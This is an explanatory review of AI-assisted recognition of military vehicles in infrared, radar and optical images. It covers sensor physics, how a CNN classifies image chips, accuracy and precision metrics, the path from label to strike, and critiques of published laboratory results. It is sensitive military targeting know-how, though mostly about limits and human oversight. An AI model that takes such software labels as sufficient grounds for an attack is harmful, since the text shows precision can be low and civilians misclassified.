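# AI-assisted recognition of military vehicles in infrared, radar and optical images: methods, reliability and human oversight

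## How sensors and neural networks recognise a vehicle

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to classes. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s, much of the time on finding and naming ground vehicles in images from aircraft. Armed forces want it because drones, aircraft and satellites collect more imagery than people can look through. In the engineering textbook *Automatic target recognition*, Schachter (2020) describes human analysts as very good at analysing video until they tire or lose concentration. He adds that an ATR system reduces a large amount of imagery to a short list of objects.

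For decades, engineers chose by hand which features the software should compare, such as outlines, textures or patterns of radar echoes. When Ratches surveyed the field for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011), most systems still matched shapes against stored templates or models, and they gave useful results only in low to moderate background clutter. Neural networks, which learn from labelled examples which features to compare, have since displaced those methods. According to Schachter, nearly all automatic target recognition (ATR) systems used them to classify targets by 2020.

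A system can detect a vehicle (something is there), recognise it (it is a tank) or identify it (it is a T-72). These levels go back to John Johnson, a US Army night-vision scientist who worked out in the late 1950s how much image detail an observer needs for each task. Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Ratches adds a level, "classification", for telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, while most papers on neural networks use that word for any assignment to a class. The level matters a good deal when interpreting a quoted percentage. d'Acremont, Fablet and colleagues (2019) scored recognition and identification separately in *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems*, so a network that mistakes one type of armoured car for another fails at identification but succeeds at recognition. Even a correct identification does not show whose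 vehicle it is, since Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72.

In aided recognition, software advises a person, who decides what the object is. Ratches reserves "automatic" for cases with no such person, such as a missile that selects its target in the last phase of flight. Schachter notes that most systems called ATR (automatic target recognition) are aids in this sense. Aided and automatic systems may use the same algorithm and differ in how its output is used.

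### What each sensor records

An infrared image forms mainly from the heat objects give off. Military cameras commonly work at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 12 micrometres, roughly ten or more times as long as those of visible light. They need no lamp or daylight, which is why *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) calls thermal infrared the predominant sensor on ground-based tactical platforms.

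A thermal image shows differences in apparent temperature, so a vehicle's engine, exhaust pipe, wheels, driveshaft and internal heaters each look different depending on whether they are in use or were recently. One tank can therefore produce many quite different images. A cold vehicle that has stood still for hours may blend into the ground behind it, and d'Acremont and colleagues add that engine smoke can hide part of a running one. Sun, rain and season also change the background. The vehicle and the ground warm and cool at different speeds, and about twice a day they can reach the same apparent temperature, which removes the contrast between them. Specialists call this thermal crossover. *Prediction of thermal crossover based on imaging measurements over the diurnal cycle* (Retief, Willers and Wheeler, 2003) addresses how to forecast it.

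Cold vehicles also complicate evaluation, because a detector's ranking can depend partly on how many of them appear in the test images. Schachter compared simple detectors on infrared images, including one that looked for patches warmer than their surroundings and one that accepted patches either warmer or cooler. The first scored better, but Schachter points out that it would not have ranked among the best if the test images had contained more cold vehicles on warm ground.

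Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and records their echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The resolution of a radar image depends on the ratio of wavelength to antenna length. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite using a wavelength of 5 centimetres would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres on the ground. SAR avoids the need for such a long antenna by moving a short one along the flight path and combining the successive echoes as if one long antenna had received them.

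A radar image looks like a photograph but follows different rules. According to NASA's guidance on reading these images, smooth surfaces such as calm water appear black because they reflect the pulse away from the radar, while rough surfaces appear bright. The top of a tall object may return its echo before the base does and so appear shifted towards the radar, an effect called layover. The area behind the object returns no echo and appears as a shadow. The whole image also has a grain called speckle, because each cell contains several small reflectors that the radar cannot separate, and their echoes reinforce or cancel one another. Unlike ordinary noise, speckle would be the same in a second pass under identical conditions.

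Vehicles are hard to recognise in radar images mainly because their appearance changes with the viewing angle. A vehicle appears largely as a few bright points, where corners and flat plates reflect the pulse straight back. If the vehicle turns slightly, or the radar views it a little more steeply from above, other corners and plates produce the bright points. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) names this sensitivity among the field's core problems, which increases the differences between images of one vehicle type and reduces those between images of different types. The images also contain little detail. The standard public collection of radar images of military vehicles has a resolution of about 0.3 metres, so a seven-metre hull spans little more than twenty cells.

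Optical images, taken in visible light, are the easiest for people to read and the cheapest to collect. They show colour and texture but fail in darkness and under cloud. *Assessment of Various Multimodal Fusion Approaches* (Narayanan, Wood and Lewis, 2023) gives wavelengths of 380 to 750 nanometres for visible light and 2.5 to 3.75 centimetres for the radar band in its data. Because of this difference, methods that work on photographs may do badly on radar. Shorter wavelengths usually also give finer detail, but in the competition data described in *NTIRE 2021 Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge* (Liu, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021), the radar cut-outs of vehicles measured about 55 pixels across and the optical ones 31. The radar's main weakness in that data was moving vehicles, because motion during the collection of echoes distorts the image. The argument for combining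 the two sensors is that they fail under different conditions.

Researchers use the term "operating conditions" for everything that changes a vehicle's appearance, such as angle, range, weather, terrain, an open hatch or a turned turret. Nobody can photograph every combination, so tests have to use a sample that represents them all. Ratches reports that the choice of sample is usually a major point of dispute between government evaluators and the companies whose software they test.

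### One image chip through a network

A recognition system must both find a vehicle and classify it. In Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 design for radar, a fast first stage discards background that clearly contains no target, a second removes natural objects from the remaining candidates, and a third classifies what is left. Some newer networks, such as YOLOatr, find and classify vehicles in a single pass. D'Acremont and colleagues kept the stages separate because they considered separate modules easier to understand and evaluate. Their network is small enough to follow from start to finish.

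The classifier's input is an image chip, a small cut-out around one detected object. The software expands the box around the vehicle by a tenth into a square, then resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels. Near and distant trucks therefore fill the chip equally, but their real size remains uncertain. Schachter calls scale the critical issue in optical and infrared classification, because one cannot tell a hummingbird from a helicopter without knowing the range. Enlarging the image also adds no detail, so if a vehicle covered fifteen pixels at long range, the chip still contains only fifteen pixels' worth of information about it.

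The chip is a grid of numbers, one brightness value x(i, j) for each pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over this grid. Each filter in the first layer is a square of 5 by 5 weights w. At every position the network multiplies the 25 weights by the 25 pixels beneath them, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a simple function f, which here leaves positive results alone and shrinks negative ones:

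y(i, j) = f( b + Σ w(r, s) · x(i + r, j + s) ), with r and s running from 0 to 4.

A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right detects edges by giving large values wherever a dark area meets a bright area to its right. The first layer has sixteen filters, and each produces a map of 124 by 124 values because a window five pixels wide fits into 124 positions along a row of 128.

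After a second layer of filters, the network pools the maps by dividing each into blocks of 2 by 2 and keeping only the largest value in each block, so a map of 120 by 120 shrinks to 60 by 60. This preserves strong responses but makes their positions slightly less exact. The network then repeats the filtering and pooling. The first layer could respond only to single edges, but filters in later layers combine all the maps of the layer before, so they can respond to arrangements of edges and hot spots, perhaps a row of wheels. After six layers of filters and three rounds of pooling, 64 maps of 7 by 7 remain. A last layer combines these into eight maps, one for each vehicle type on the network's list, and the average of the 49 values in each map is the score for that type. Averaging makes the scores less dependent on where the vehicle sits in the chip, which helps when the detector has cropped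 it badly.

Raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For scores z₁ to z₈, the value for class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / ( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₈) ).

If a network gives three classes scores of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives softmax values of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network chooses the class with the largest value, and that value commonly serves as its confidence score.

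The network learns from labelled chips, without an engineer writing rules such as "tanks have long barrels". Its weights start out random. During training, the computer runs the chips through the network, compares the softmax values with the correct labels, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have given the correct class a higher value. It repeats this many thousands of times. The network can therefore learn to use anything that separates the classes in the training images, whether or not it belongs to the vehicle. Zhou and colleagues warn that networks may therefore rely on correlations that hold within one data set but no longer hold when conditions change.

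The softmax output also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −2, −4 and −5 give the same 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 as scores of 3, 1 and 0, though the lower scores may mean that the chip resembles none of the classes. The values must sum to one over the listed labels, which do not include "something else", so an object of an unfamiliar kind receives one of the known labels, possibly with high confidence.

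The effect of a fixed list of labels depends on what is on it. *FDCT* (2025), a study of classification with several sensors, gives the ten labels of a much-used US collection of infrared and optical images: a pickup, a sport vehicle and eight pieces of Soviet-designed military equipment. A network limited to those labels cannot classify an ambulance correctly. Narayanan and colleagues deliberately confined their networks to "a closed number of immutable classes". Their ten labels are all military, so the classifier would label any civilian car that reached it as a military vehicle. Designers can set a minimum confidence, below which the software gives no answer, or add a class called "unknown". But a minimum does not stop wrong answers given with high confidence, and the network learns the "unknown" class only from the examples someone collected for it. Schachter observes that real target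 lists also depend on the mission and may change from day to day.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the software has only to flag military vehicles and leave others alone. A flag on a military vehicle is a true positive (TP), and a flag on anything else is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A military vehicle without a flag is a false negative (FN), and a civilian one without a flag a true negative (TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

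- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases: the share of all answers that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN): the share of military vehicles that the software flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP): the share of flags that are right.
- False alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN): the share of other objects that the software flags by mistake.

Military writers often use "probability of detection" for recall, and Safdar and colleagues give "probability of target declaration" as the military name for precision. For airborne sensors, engineers may instead count false alarms per square kilometre, because a landscape has no well-defined number of "other objects" to divide by.

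When there are several classes, the counts go into a confusion matrix. The example below uses invented numbers. Each row covers 100 vehicles of one true type, and the columns show which labels the software gave them.

| True type | Label: T-72 | Label: M60 | Label: cargo truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| M60 tank | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Cargo truck | 4 | 6 | 90 |

The correct answers, on the diagonal, total 235 of 300, which is an identification accuracy of 78%. Most of the errors confuse one tank with the other. If any tank label counts as right for any tank, accuracy rises to 93%, which is the figure for recognition. The first row gives the recall for the T-72, which is 70%. The first column gives its precision, which is 74%, because 70 of the 94 vehicles labelled T-72 are T-72s. The bottom row is the most important for assessing the risk of mistaken attacks, because it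 shows that ten trucks in a hundred were labelled as tanks, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

Like many test sets, the matrix has equal numbers of each vehicle type, which real traffic does not. In another invented case, 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military, and the software flags 95% of them and, by mistake, 5% of the other 9,900. This gives 95 true positives and 495 false alarms, so the precision is about 16%, because only 95 of the 590 flags are right. The accuracy is still 95%, but software that never flagged anything would reach 99%. If half the vehicles had been military, the same software would have had a precision of 95%. Recall and false alarm rate describe the software under given conditions, but precision also depends on how rare the targets are, so a test on balanced classes can be a poor guide to how many flags will be right over a city.

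A precision of 16% may still be useful for a first sift, provided that a competent person checks the flagged vehicles, but it would be disastrous as grounds for an attack. At one minute per vehicle, a person would need about a week of non-stop work to check all 10,000 vehicles, but only about ten hours to check the 590 that were flagged.

Designers can raise the threshold for flagging a vehicle, which gives fewer false alarms but more missed vehicles. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting detections against false alarms at every threshold. Networks that locate vehicles as well as name them are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct only if the network's box overlaps the true box enough, commonly when the area they share is at least half the total area they cover. The score averages precision over different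 levels of recall, and then over classes. It is convenient for comparing detectors, but it does not estimate the chance that a given flag is right.

The scoring rules also leave room for judgement. Schachter notes that the file of correct answers may include targets the software is not required to find, such as those out of range or invisible to the eye. This is fair to the designer, but recall is then measured only on the vehicles that someone judged possible to find.

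### From a label to a strike

A recognition system outputs a target report, which generally includes at least the object's position in the image, its latitude and longitude, the classes assigned to it and a probability estimate for each class. In aided use, the report goes to an analyst or operator, often through a decision-support system. This software gathers data from many sources and proposes options, including targets, to the people who decide. The best-known example is Project Maven, the US programme that began applying computer vision to military imagery in 2017.

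Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature made with the AI Now Institute, divides AI-assisted targeting into six stages: sensor data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment afterwards. Its story is fictional and simplified, and both organisations are critics of military AI, so it shows where errors can enter but not how often they do. In the story, software first uses satellite images to detect unusual traffic at a disused community centre. Later, a drone's software labels trucks, "large boxes or crates" and men of military age. An analyst then concludes that the crates probably hold material connected with recent attacks, and urges a strike.

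The conclusion could be false even if every one of those labels were correct. The label "truck" describes a vehicle's shape. A confidence score of 0.97 for that label has no bearing on whether the truck carries ammunition or flour, who is driving it or who is standing nearby. Few civilians own a tank, so the label "tank" is stronger evidence that a vehicle is military, and a mistaken label does more damage. The checks between report and attack are therefore important. In 2020 Schachter wrote that virtually all recognition systems left decisions about weapons to people. This arrangement, in which a person must approve an action before it goes ahead, is called a human in the loop. Schachter also expected people to defer to the software once it outperformed them, and to remain in the loop only "for ethical cover". This prediction is related to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's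 advice without enough checking.

Several kinds of evidence help show how far these systems can be trusted, but each has limits. In laboratory tests the right answers are known, so researchers can compare methods and measure how a change of angle or range affects a score. But the researchers who publish these tests mostly evaluate their own software, and Schachter advises treating all such figures as "ballpark predictions" of performance in combat. Experiments with human users measure how well person and machine perform together, which can be worse than either's score suggests, though the tasks are usually simulated and little is at stake. Military trials add real sensors, terrain and crews, but armed forces publish only some of the results. Records of actual strikes cover the cases that matter most, yet outsiders can seldom use them to distinguish software errors from human ones. Legal analysis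 sets out how much checking the law requires before an attack, and therefore what the other evidence would have to establish.

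## Laboratory tests on infrared images

Networks that recognise everyday objects learn from millions of labelled photographs, but no comparable collection exists for military vehicles in infrared. In *Infrared Variation Optimized Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Robust Automatic Ground Target* (2017), Kim, Song and Kim contrasted AlexNet, a well-known network trained on 1.2 million colour photographs, with another group's infrared classifier, trained on 378 images. Small collections are still in use. One of those in *FDCT* contains 461 pairs of infrared images across seven labels, an average of 66 pairs per label. The US Department of Defense's Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC) has publicly appealed for labelled aerial infrared video.

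Safdar and colleagues attribute the shortage of images to military confidentiality. Researchers also cannot easily film vehicles in areas they cannot enter. D'Acremont and colleagues note that even when images exist, the labels may give only a broad category such as "car" or "truck". Infrared recognition also requires many examples of each vehicle, because a vehicle's appearance changes so much with heat and weather.

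### The SENSIAC images

Many researchers therefore work with one US Army collection, which Safdar and colleagues call the largest and most comprehensive public one for ground-based military platforms. The Military Sensing Information Analysis Center (SENSIAC) released it to the public on 1 August 2008. DSIAC now distributes it, and papers call the collection by either name. DSIAC lists it as approved for public release, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes it as open only to researchers in NATO countries.

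The films show ten vehicles and people on foot. Two of the vehicles are civilian, a pickup and a sport utility vehicle (SUV), and only one, the T-72, is a battle tank. The Army filmed each vehicle in desert terrain, by day and by night, at nine distances from 1 to 5 kilometres. The vehicles drove in circles so that the camera recorded them from all sides. Each film lasts one minute and has 1,800 frames. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) lists 189 infrared films and 97 optical ones, for totals of 340,200 infrared frames and 174,600 optical frames. *FDCT* gives the same two totals but with the sensors reversed.

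The images are less varied than these totals suggest. The vehicles drove at 10 miles an hour, so they moved about 15 centimetres between frames, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a researcher puts a random 70% of the frames into the training set, more than nine in ten of the remaining frames will have an immediate neighbour in it. A network can then do well on the test by remembering near-identical frames from training. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) warns that much of the earlier work on this collection sampled training and test frames in this way, and that the resulting scores can be unrealistically high.

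The collection also has a limited viewpoint. The camera stood to the side of the circle and only slightly above it, so the images poorly represent what a drone records when it looks steeply down. In its appeal for new data, DSIAC lists "Air to Ground" first among the features it wants.

### Training on simulated vehicles

Simulated images can make up for the shortage of real ones. The software starts with a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, assigns temperatures to its surfaces, and calculates what a camera would record through the air in given weather conditions. It can show a tank from any angle, with a warm or cold engine, and it labels every image correctly. But a network trained on these images may learn features of the simulation that real vehicles lack.

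Early tests did not always check for this. Kim and colleagues simulated ten military and six civilian vehicles, including a bus and a fire engine. They tested on the training images, with artificial noise and blur added. The results therefore measure how well a network tolerates a poor image, but not whether it can recognise a vehicle from a new angle or in a real scene.

D’Acremont and colleagues set a harder test in 2019. They trained networks only on simulated images and then scored them on 40,000 real ones. To find out how much realism matters, they built three training sets:

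- The basic set had 17,280 images of six vehicles, with heat shown as flat, uniform hot spots.
- The refined set had 23,040 images of eight vehicles. The software modelled how heat spreads across each surface, which produced smoother transitions.
- The calibrated set had the same scenes and vehicles as the refined set, but the team adjusted the heat patterns to match real infrared images and temperatures measured on real vehicles.

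The calibrated set shows that simulation reduces the need for real data without removing it, since someone still has to measure the vehicles.

Every classifier in the study did better on the real images after training on the refined or calibrated set than after training on the basic one. The team's own small network scored 14.67 percentage points higher in identification with the calibrated set than with the basic set. Greater realism does not explain all of this gain, because the basic set was also smaller and lacked one of the trucks in the real images, so a network trained on it could never identify that truck. The refined and calibrated sets make a fairer comparison because they differ only in their heat patterns. Training on the calibrated set instead of the refined one raised the small network's scores by about 8.5 points in identification and 7.4 in recognition.

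D'Acremont and colleagues also compared other classifiers with a baseline, an earlier infrared network by Rodger, Connor and Robertson with 310,000 adjustable weights. The other classifiers included a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that here sorted images by hand-chosen outline features, and two much larger networks designed for ordinary photographs. The table shows how much better or worse each classifier did than the baseline on the real images, after training on the calibrated set.

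| Classifier | Weights | Identification | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | not comparable | −1.92 | +9.00 |
| Bilinear CNN | 285 million | −6.29 | +3.38 |
| Inception v3 | 23 million | −1.25 | +7.82 |
| Small network without averaging | 540,000 | +8.10 | +6.35 |
| Small network with averaging | 130,000 | +19.54 | +14.38 |

The network with the fewest weights improved the most, gaining 19.54 points in identification. The two large networks were worse than the baseline at telling individual vehicle types apart, and even the SVM was better than they were at recognising the broader category.

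Much of the small network's advantage seems to come from its last step, which averages each class map over the whole chip. Without that step, its gain in identification fell to 8.10 points.

Suppose that four of the 49 cells in the map for one type of tank have the value 9.8 and the rest are zero. The sum is 39.2, and dividing it by 49 gives a score of 0.8. Now suppose that the detector has cropped the chip badly, so that the tank sits to one side. The network applies the same filters at every position, so they still respond to the same hot spots, and the four high values appear in other cells. Their sum is still 39.2, so the score is still 0.8. (In practice this holds only approximately, because pooling makes the result depend a little on the exact size of the shift.)

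The version without averaging used a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position. If the engine was always in the same part of the chip during training, a shifted engine is scored with weights that the network learned for something else. With averaging, the score still halves to 0.4 if the shift pushes two of the four cells out of the chip.

D'Acremont and colleagues tested this by shifting each vehicle's bounding box by 10% to 50% of its width or height. None of the networks had been trained on off-centre chips. The small network still identified more than 80% of the vehicles when the box was shifted by up to 30%, while the other classifiers did so only for shifts of up to 10%. A sideways shift of 30% is severe because the chip is only a tenth wider than a vehicle seen from the side, so about a quarter of the vehicle's length falls outside it. Averaging did not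 help with every kind of error, and the SVM did slightly better when the box was too large.

The off-centre test used simulated images because it required exact vehicle positions, which the hand-drawn boxes on the real images did not provide. The 4,096 test images were held back at random from the calibrated set, so they came from the same simulator as the training images. The score of 80% therefore reflects tolerance of bad cropping but not any drop in performance on real images.

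For the real images, the text and tables give only gains and losses, not the share of vehicles that a network identified correctly. The tables use percent signs without specifying whether these mean percentage points or a proportion of the baseline's score. If they mean points, the more natural reading, we can set rough limits. In their published replies to the journal's reviewers, d'Acremont and colleagues reported that a simple decision tree scored 42.61 points below the baseline. Since scores must fall between 0% and 100%, the baseline must have identified between 43% and 80% of the real vehicles, and the small network between 62% and 100%. That range is too wide to show whether the network would be useful in practice.

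In a later comparison table, Safdar and colleagues list the study with an accuracy of 70% on ten classes at a distance of one kilometre. The study's small network had eight classes, and no such result appears in the paper's text or tables. The closest figure is in a remark that identification stayed above 70% for chips with simulated errors of position or size.

The reported gains may be somewhat too high. The team trained each network at least ten times and kept the best result on a validation set. The small network's identification score had a standard deviation of 2.82 points from run to run, and the best of ten runs is typically about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Keeping the best run could therefore raise a score by around four points if the selection used the same images as the final score, and by less if it did not. This affects the gains less than the absolute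 scores, because every network was selected the same way. The two tables of gains also give different figures for the improvement from the basic to the calibrated set. They differ by about two points for the small network and by eleven for the version without averaging. Different training runs might explain this.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions by repeating the test. The team told reviewers that it could not release its data and that the test images were confidential. A caption names SENSIAC as the source of the real images, but they include two types of battle tank and the public SENSIAC collection has only one, so at least some probably came from elsewhere. One author, Guillaume Quin, worked for the missile maker MBDA, which has an interest in such software. The study is reasonable evidence that realistic heat patterns and averaging help a small network, but it cannot show how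 often such a network would be right in use.

### Newer networks in unfamiliar conditions

More recent studies do report absolute scores, but their meaning depends on how much the test images differ from the training images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested ready-made detectors on new military images. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga et al., 2026) converted optical images into infrared ones for training. The table compares the designs of these studies with those of two earlier studies on the SENSIAC images. All scores are mean average precision (mAP). The scores in the first four rows require a 50% overlap between boxes, while those from Eker et al. are averaged over thresholds from 50% to 95%, which gives lower numbers.

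| Study | Labels tested | What was new in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and colleagues, familiar distances | Four vehicle types | Other frames from the same films | 99.6% |
| Safdar and colleagues, longer distance | Four vehicle types | A distance of 3 km | 37.7% |
| Mital and colleagues | Eight vehicle types | Side views | 90.0%, or up to 96.1% with simulated images |
| Liezenga and colleagues | "Person" and "vehicle" | Places, vehicles and cameras | 29.3% |
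| Eker and colleagues | "Vehicle" only | Infrared images from two other collections | 60.1% and 38.4% with translated images |

In July 2025, Safdar and colleagues published YOLOatr, a version of the widely used fast detector YOLOv5 with changes that help it find small objects. They trained it on films shot by day and night at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. In the test at familiar distances, it scored 99.6% on other frames from those distances. The collection has one film for each combination of vehicle, distance and time of day, so these frames must have come from the same films as the training frames. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well YOLOatr would perform on new scenes.

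At 3 kilometres the score fell to 37.7%, still above the unmodified detector's 26.3%. The abstract gives only the 99.6% score. A vehicle at 3 kilometres looks only a sixth smaller than at 2.5 kilometres, and the network had trained on vehicles whose apparent size varied by a factor of two and a half, so smaller size alone may not explain the drop. Safdar and colleagues also suggest that the background changed and the vehicles lost detail.

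At 3 kilometres, scores ranged from 16.3% for the pickup to 62.2% for the T-72. Only about 28% of the objects that the network labelled as pickups were pickups, and it found fewer than half of the pickups in the images. Safdar and colleagues suggest that military vehicles are easier to recognise because they are larger and give off more heat. If so, the software is least reliable on civilian vehicles, which are the most important to distinguish from military ones. These figures do not show how many civilian vehicles the network labelled as military, and Safdar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare false alarm rates.

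YOLOatr did better when it only had to find vehicles, not name them. After training on images taken at 4 to 4.5 kilometres, it scored 73.3% for detection at 5 kilometres. In an earlier study that Safdar and colleagues cite, an older detector called YOLOv3 fell from 95.87% at the training distances to 3.52% at 5 kilometres, even on this simpler task.

A change of viewing angle lowered scores much less in tests by Mital and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute and the US Army Research Laboratory. They trained a network only on night-time images of vehicles seen from the front and rear, and it scored 90.0% on side views. The distances, site and night-time conditions were the same in training and testing, so the test isolates the effect of angle. Together with the YOLOatr results, this suggests that familiar surroundings and distances contribute a good deal to high scores on this collection,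 though the two teams used different networks.

Adding 9,000 simulated images, including side views, raised the score to 94.6%. Mital and colleagues then examined which parts of the image had misled the network. It had sometimes confused the SUV with a BTR-70, a wheeled armoured carrier, apparently because the SUV's warm bonnet resembled the carrier's hot exhaust. Making the simulated SUV's bodywork more realistic reduced these confusions from 57 to 24. The team also made the hot engine panel of the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, unrealistically dark so that the network would rely on other features, and this helped just as much. The two changes together raised the score to 96.1%.

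This complicates the 2019 finding that more realistic simulations give better results. Realism helps when it emphasizes features that distinguish one vehicle from another, but accurately copying a feature that two vehicles share can cause confusion between them. The last gain of 1.5 points needs some caution because the team diagnosed the errors partly on test images and then measured the improvement on the same side views.

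Liezenga and colleagues tested a much larger change of conditions. They used 3,316 frames from 80 videos collected by STORE, a European defence project that is building a shared military image collection. The videos were filmed from the air in France and from the ground in Norway, partly in snow, and showed T-72 tanks, armoured carriers and civilian cars, among other vehicles. Only project members have the images, so developers elsewhere could not have used them to train the detectors. The best detector, RT-DETR, scored 29.3%. The team merged all vehicles into one class because the detectors had learned from civilian images and had no labels for particular military vehicles. The test therefore measured only detection, not recognition or identification.

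This result shows how badly general-purpose detectors can do on unfamiliar military scenes, but it is not strictly evidence about infrared, because Liezenga and colleagues do not specify whether the images are infrared or optical. Further training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised the best score on the aerial images from 18.7% to 27.1% but worsened results on the ground-level images. Small objects seen from the air were the hardest to detect, and no detector reached 10% for them on the stricter measure that averages over several degrees of overlap.

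Part of the low score may come from the scoring method. Some detectors drew a box around a tank but left out the barrel, while the correct box included it. If the barrel takes up a quarter of the correct box, a box that fits the rest exactly has an overlap of 75%. That passes the 50% test but fails some stricter ones, even though the detector has found the tank. The score also covers people, who are smaller than vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge the problem with barrels but still conclude that training on military images is essential. They found that larger detectors generally did better, whereas d’Acremont and colleagues got the best results from their smallest network. This is probably because the large detectors of 2026 had already learned from huge collections of photographs and were not learning military vehicles from a small set of simulated images.

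Eker and colleagues looked for a cheaper source of infrared training images by converting optical drone images, which are plentiful and often labeled. They trained several image generators on matching optical and infrared images from three collections, then used them to convert optical images from two others. If the conversion leaves every vehicle in its place, the boxes that mark vehicles in the optical image can be reused for the infrared one. They added the converted images to a detector's training set and tested the detector on real infrared images from the same two collections. All five collections show civilian scenes, and the detector had only one label, "vehicle".

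The first test collection, Kust4K, resembles the training collections. The second, VTUAV, was filmed from a much lower altitude. The table shows how the detector's score changed with different additions to its training data.

| Added training images | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 25.6% |
| Optical images in greyscale | 59.3% | 33.7% |
| Translated images | 60.1% | 38.4% |
| Greyscale and translated images | 62.4% | 40.2% |
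| Real infrared images | 67.5% | 52.3% |

The translated images here come from the best generator, a version of Stable Diffusion. The third row uses three different translations of each optical image, and the fourth uses one. On Kust4K, plain greyscale versions of the optical images helped almost as much as translated ones. Eker and colleagues infer that much of the improvement came from showing the detector the right kinds of roads, backgrounds and viewing angles, and only part from a realistic infrared appearance. Translation added more on VTUAV, where the scenes were less familiar. The training and test scenes were only partly separate, because the detector had seen optical or translated images from the same collections. The first row is therefore the better guide to how the detector performs in a completely new setting.

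One of the generators made the detector perform worse than it did with no extra images. The generator sometimes moved the vehicles during translation, so the original bounding boxes no longer fitted and the detector learned from wrong labels. Even a generator that keeps everything in place has to estimate temperatures. An optical image of a parked truck does not show whether its engine was running ten minutes earlier, so the generator adds a heat pattern learned from other vehicles. In these experiments, those were civilian vehicles, whose heat patterns are a poor guide to those of a tank's engine deck or exhaust.

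## Laboratory tests on radar images

Research on recognising vehicles in radar images has depended on one American collection for three decades. Sandia National Laboratories gathered it in the 1990s for the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. The defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory then released part of it to the public. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, estimate that more than half of the studies in the field still use it. They attribute this to the raw radar data and viewing angles supplied with the images, the fairly even numbers of each vehicle, and the many earlier results available for comparison.

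The usual test covers ten types of vehicle. Nine are Soviet designs, such as the T-72 tank and the ZIL-131 truck, and the tenth is an American bulldozer. Each image shows one parked vehicle in the centre, on grass. The radar looked down at 17 degrees below the horizontal (the depression angle) for the 3,671 training images and at 15 degrees for the 3,203 test images. In both sets it viewed the vehicles from nearly every compass direction, in steps of about one degree, so almost every test image has a counterpart in the training set that shows the same type of vehicle from the same side. The two-degree difference in depression angle changes the images little. For example, a vehicle 2.2 metres high casts a radar shadow 7.2 metres long at 17 degrees and 8.2 metres at 15.

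CNNs have scored about 99% on this test for several years. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports 99.1% with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN first trained on photographs, and then examines what that score measures.

### Recognition from the background

To remove the vehicles, Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128 by 128 image chip, leaving only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. A network trained and tested on these strips still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

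Most of the information seems to lie in the ground itself rather than in the vehicles' shadows. At 15 degrees a shadow is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is high, so part of it could extend beyond the blacked-out square. But a smaller square, 64 pixels wide, would leave much more of the shadows visible, and accuracy with it was hardly better, at 74.9%.

A network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it because all the images of one vehicle type often have the same background, as *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) points out. One patch of grass may be taller, thinner or wetter than another, which changes its echo. If the T-72 stood on one patch during both flights and the BTR-70 on another, a network could learn to tell the patches apart.

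This does not prove that a network relies on the grass when the vehicle is also visible. Shaya's opposite experiment, which left only the central 64 by 64 pixels visible, gave 98.5%, so the vehicle and its immediate surroundings are also enough for a high score. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examines what networks rely on when the whole image is visible. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

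Here the "players" are three regions of the image: the vehicle (T), its shadow (S) and the surrounding ground, which radar engineers call clutter (C). The software replaces all three with faint noise, restores them one at a time, and records how much each step raises the network's raw score v for the correct class. The gain from restoring a region depends on what is already visible, so the method averages over all possible orders. For clutter this gives

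φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)].

Suppose that clutter adds 3 points to the score when nothing else is visible, 5 with only the vehicle, 3 with only the shadow and 6 with both. Its Shapley value is then 1 + 0.83 + 0.5 + 2, or about 4.3. If the whole image scores 12 points and an empty image scores zero, clutter accounts for 36% of the score.

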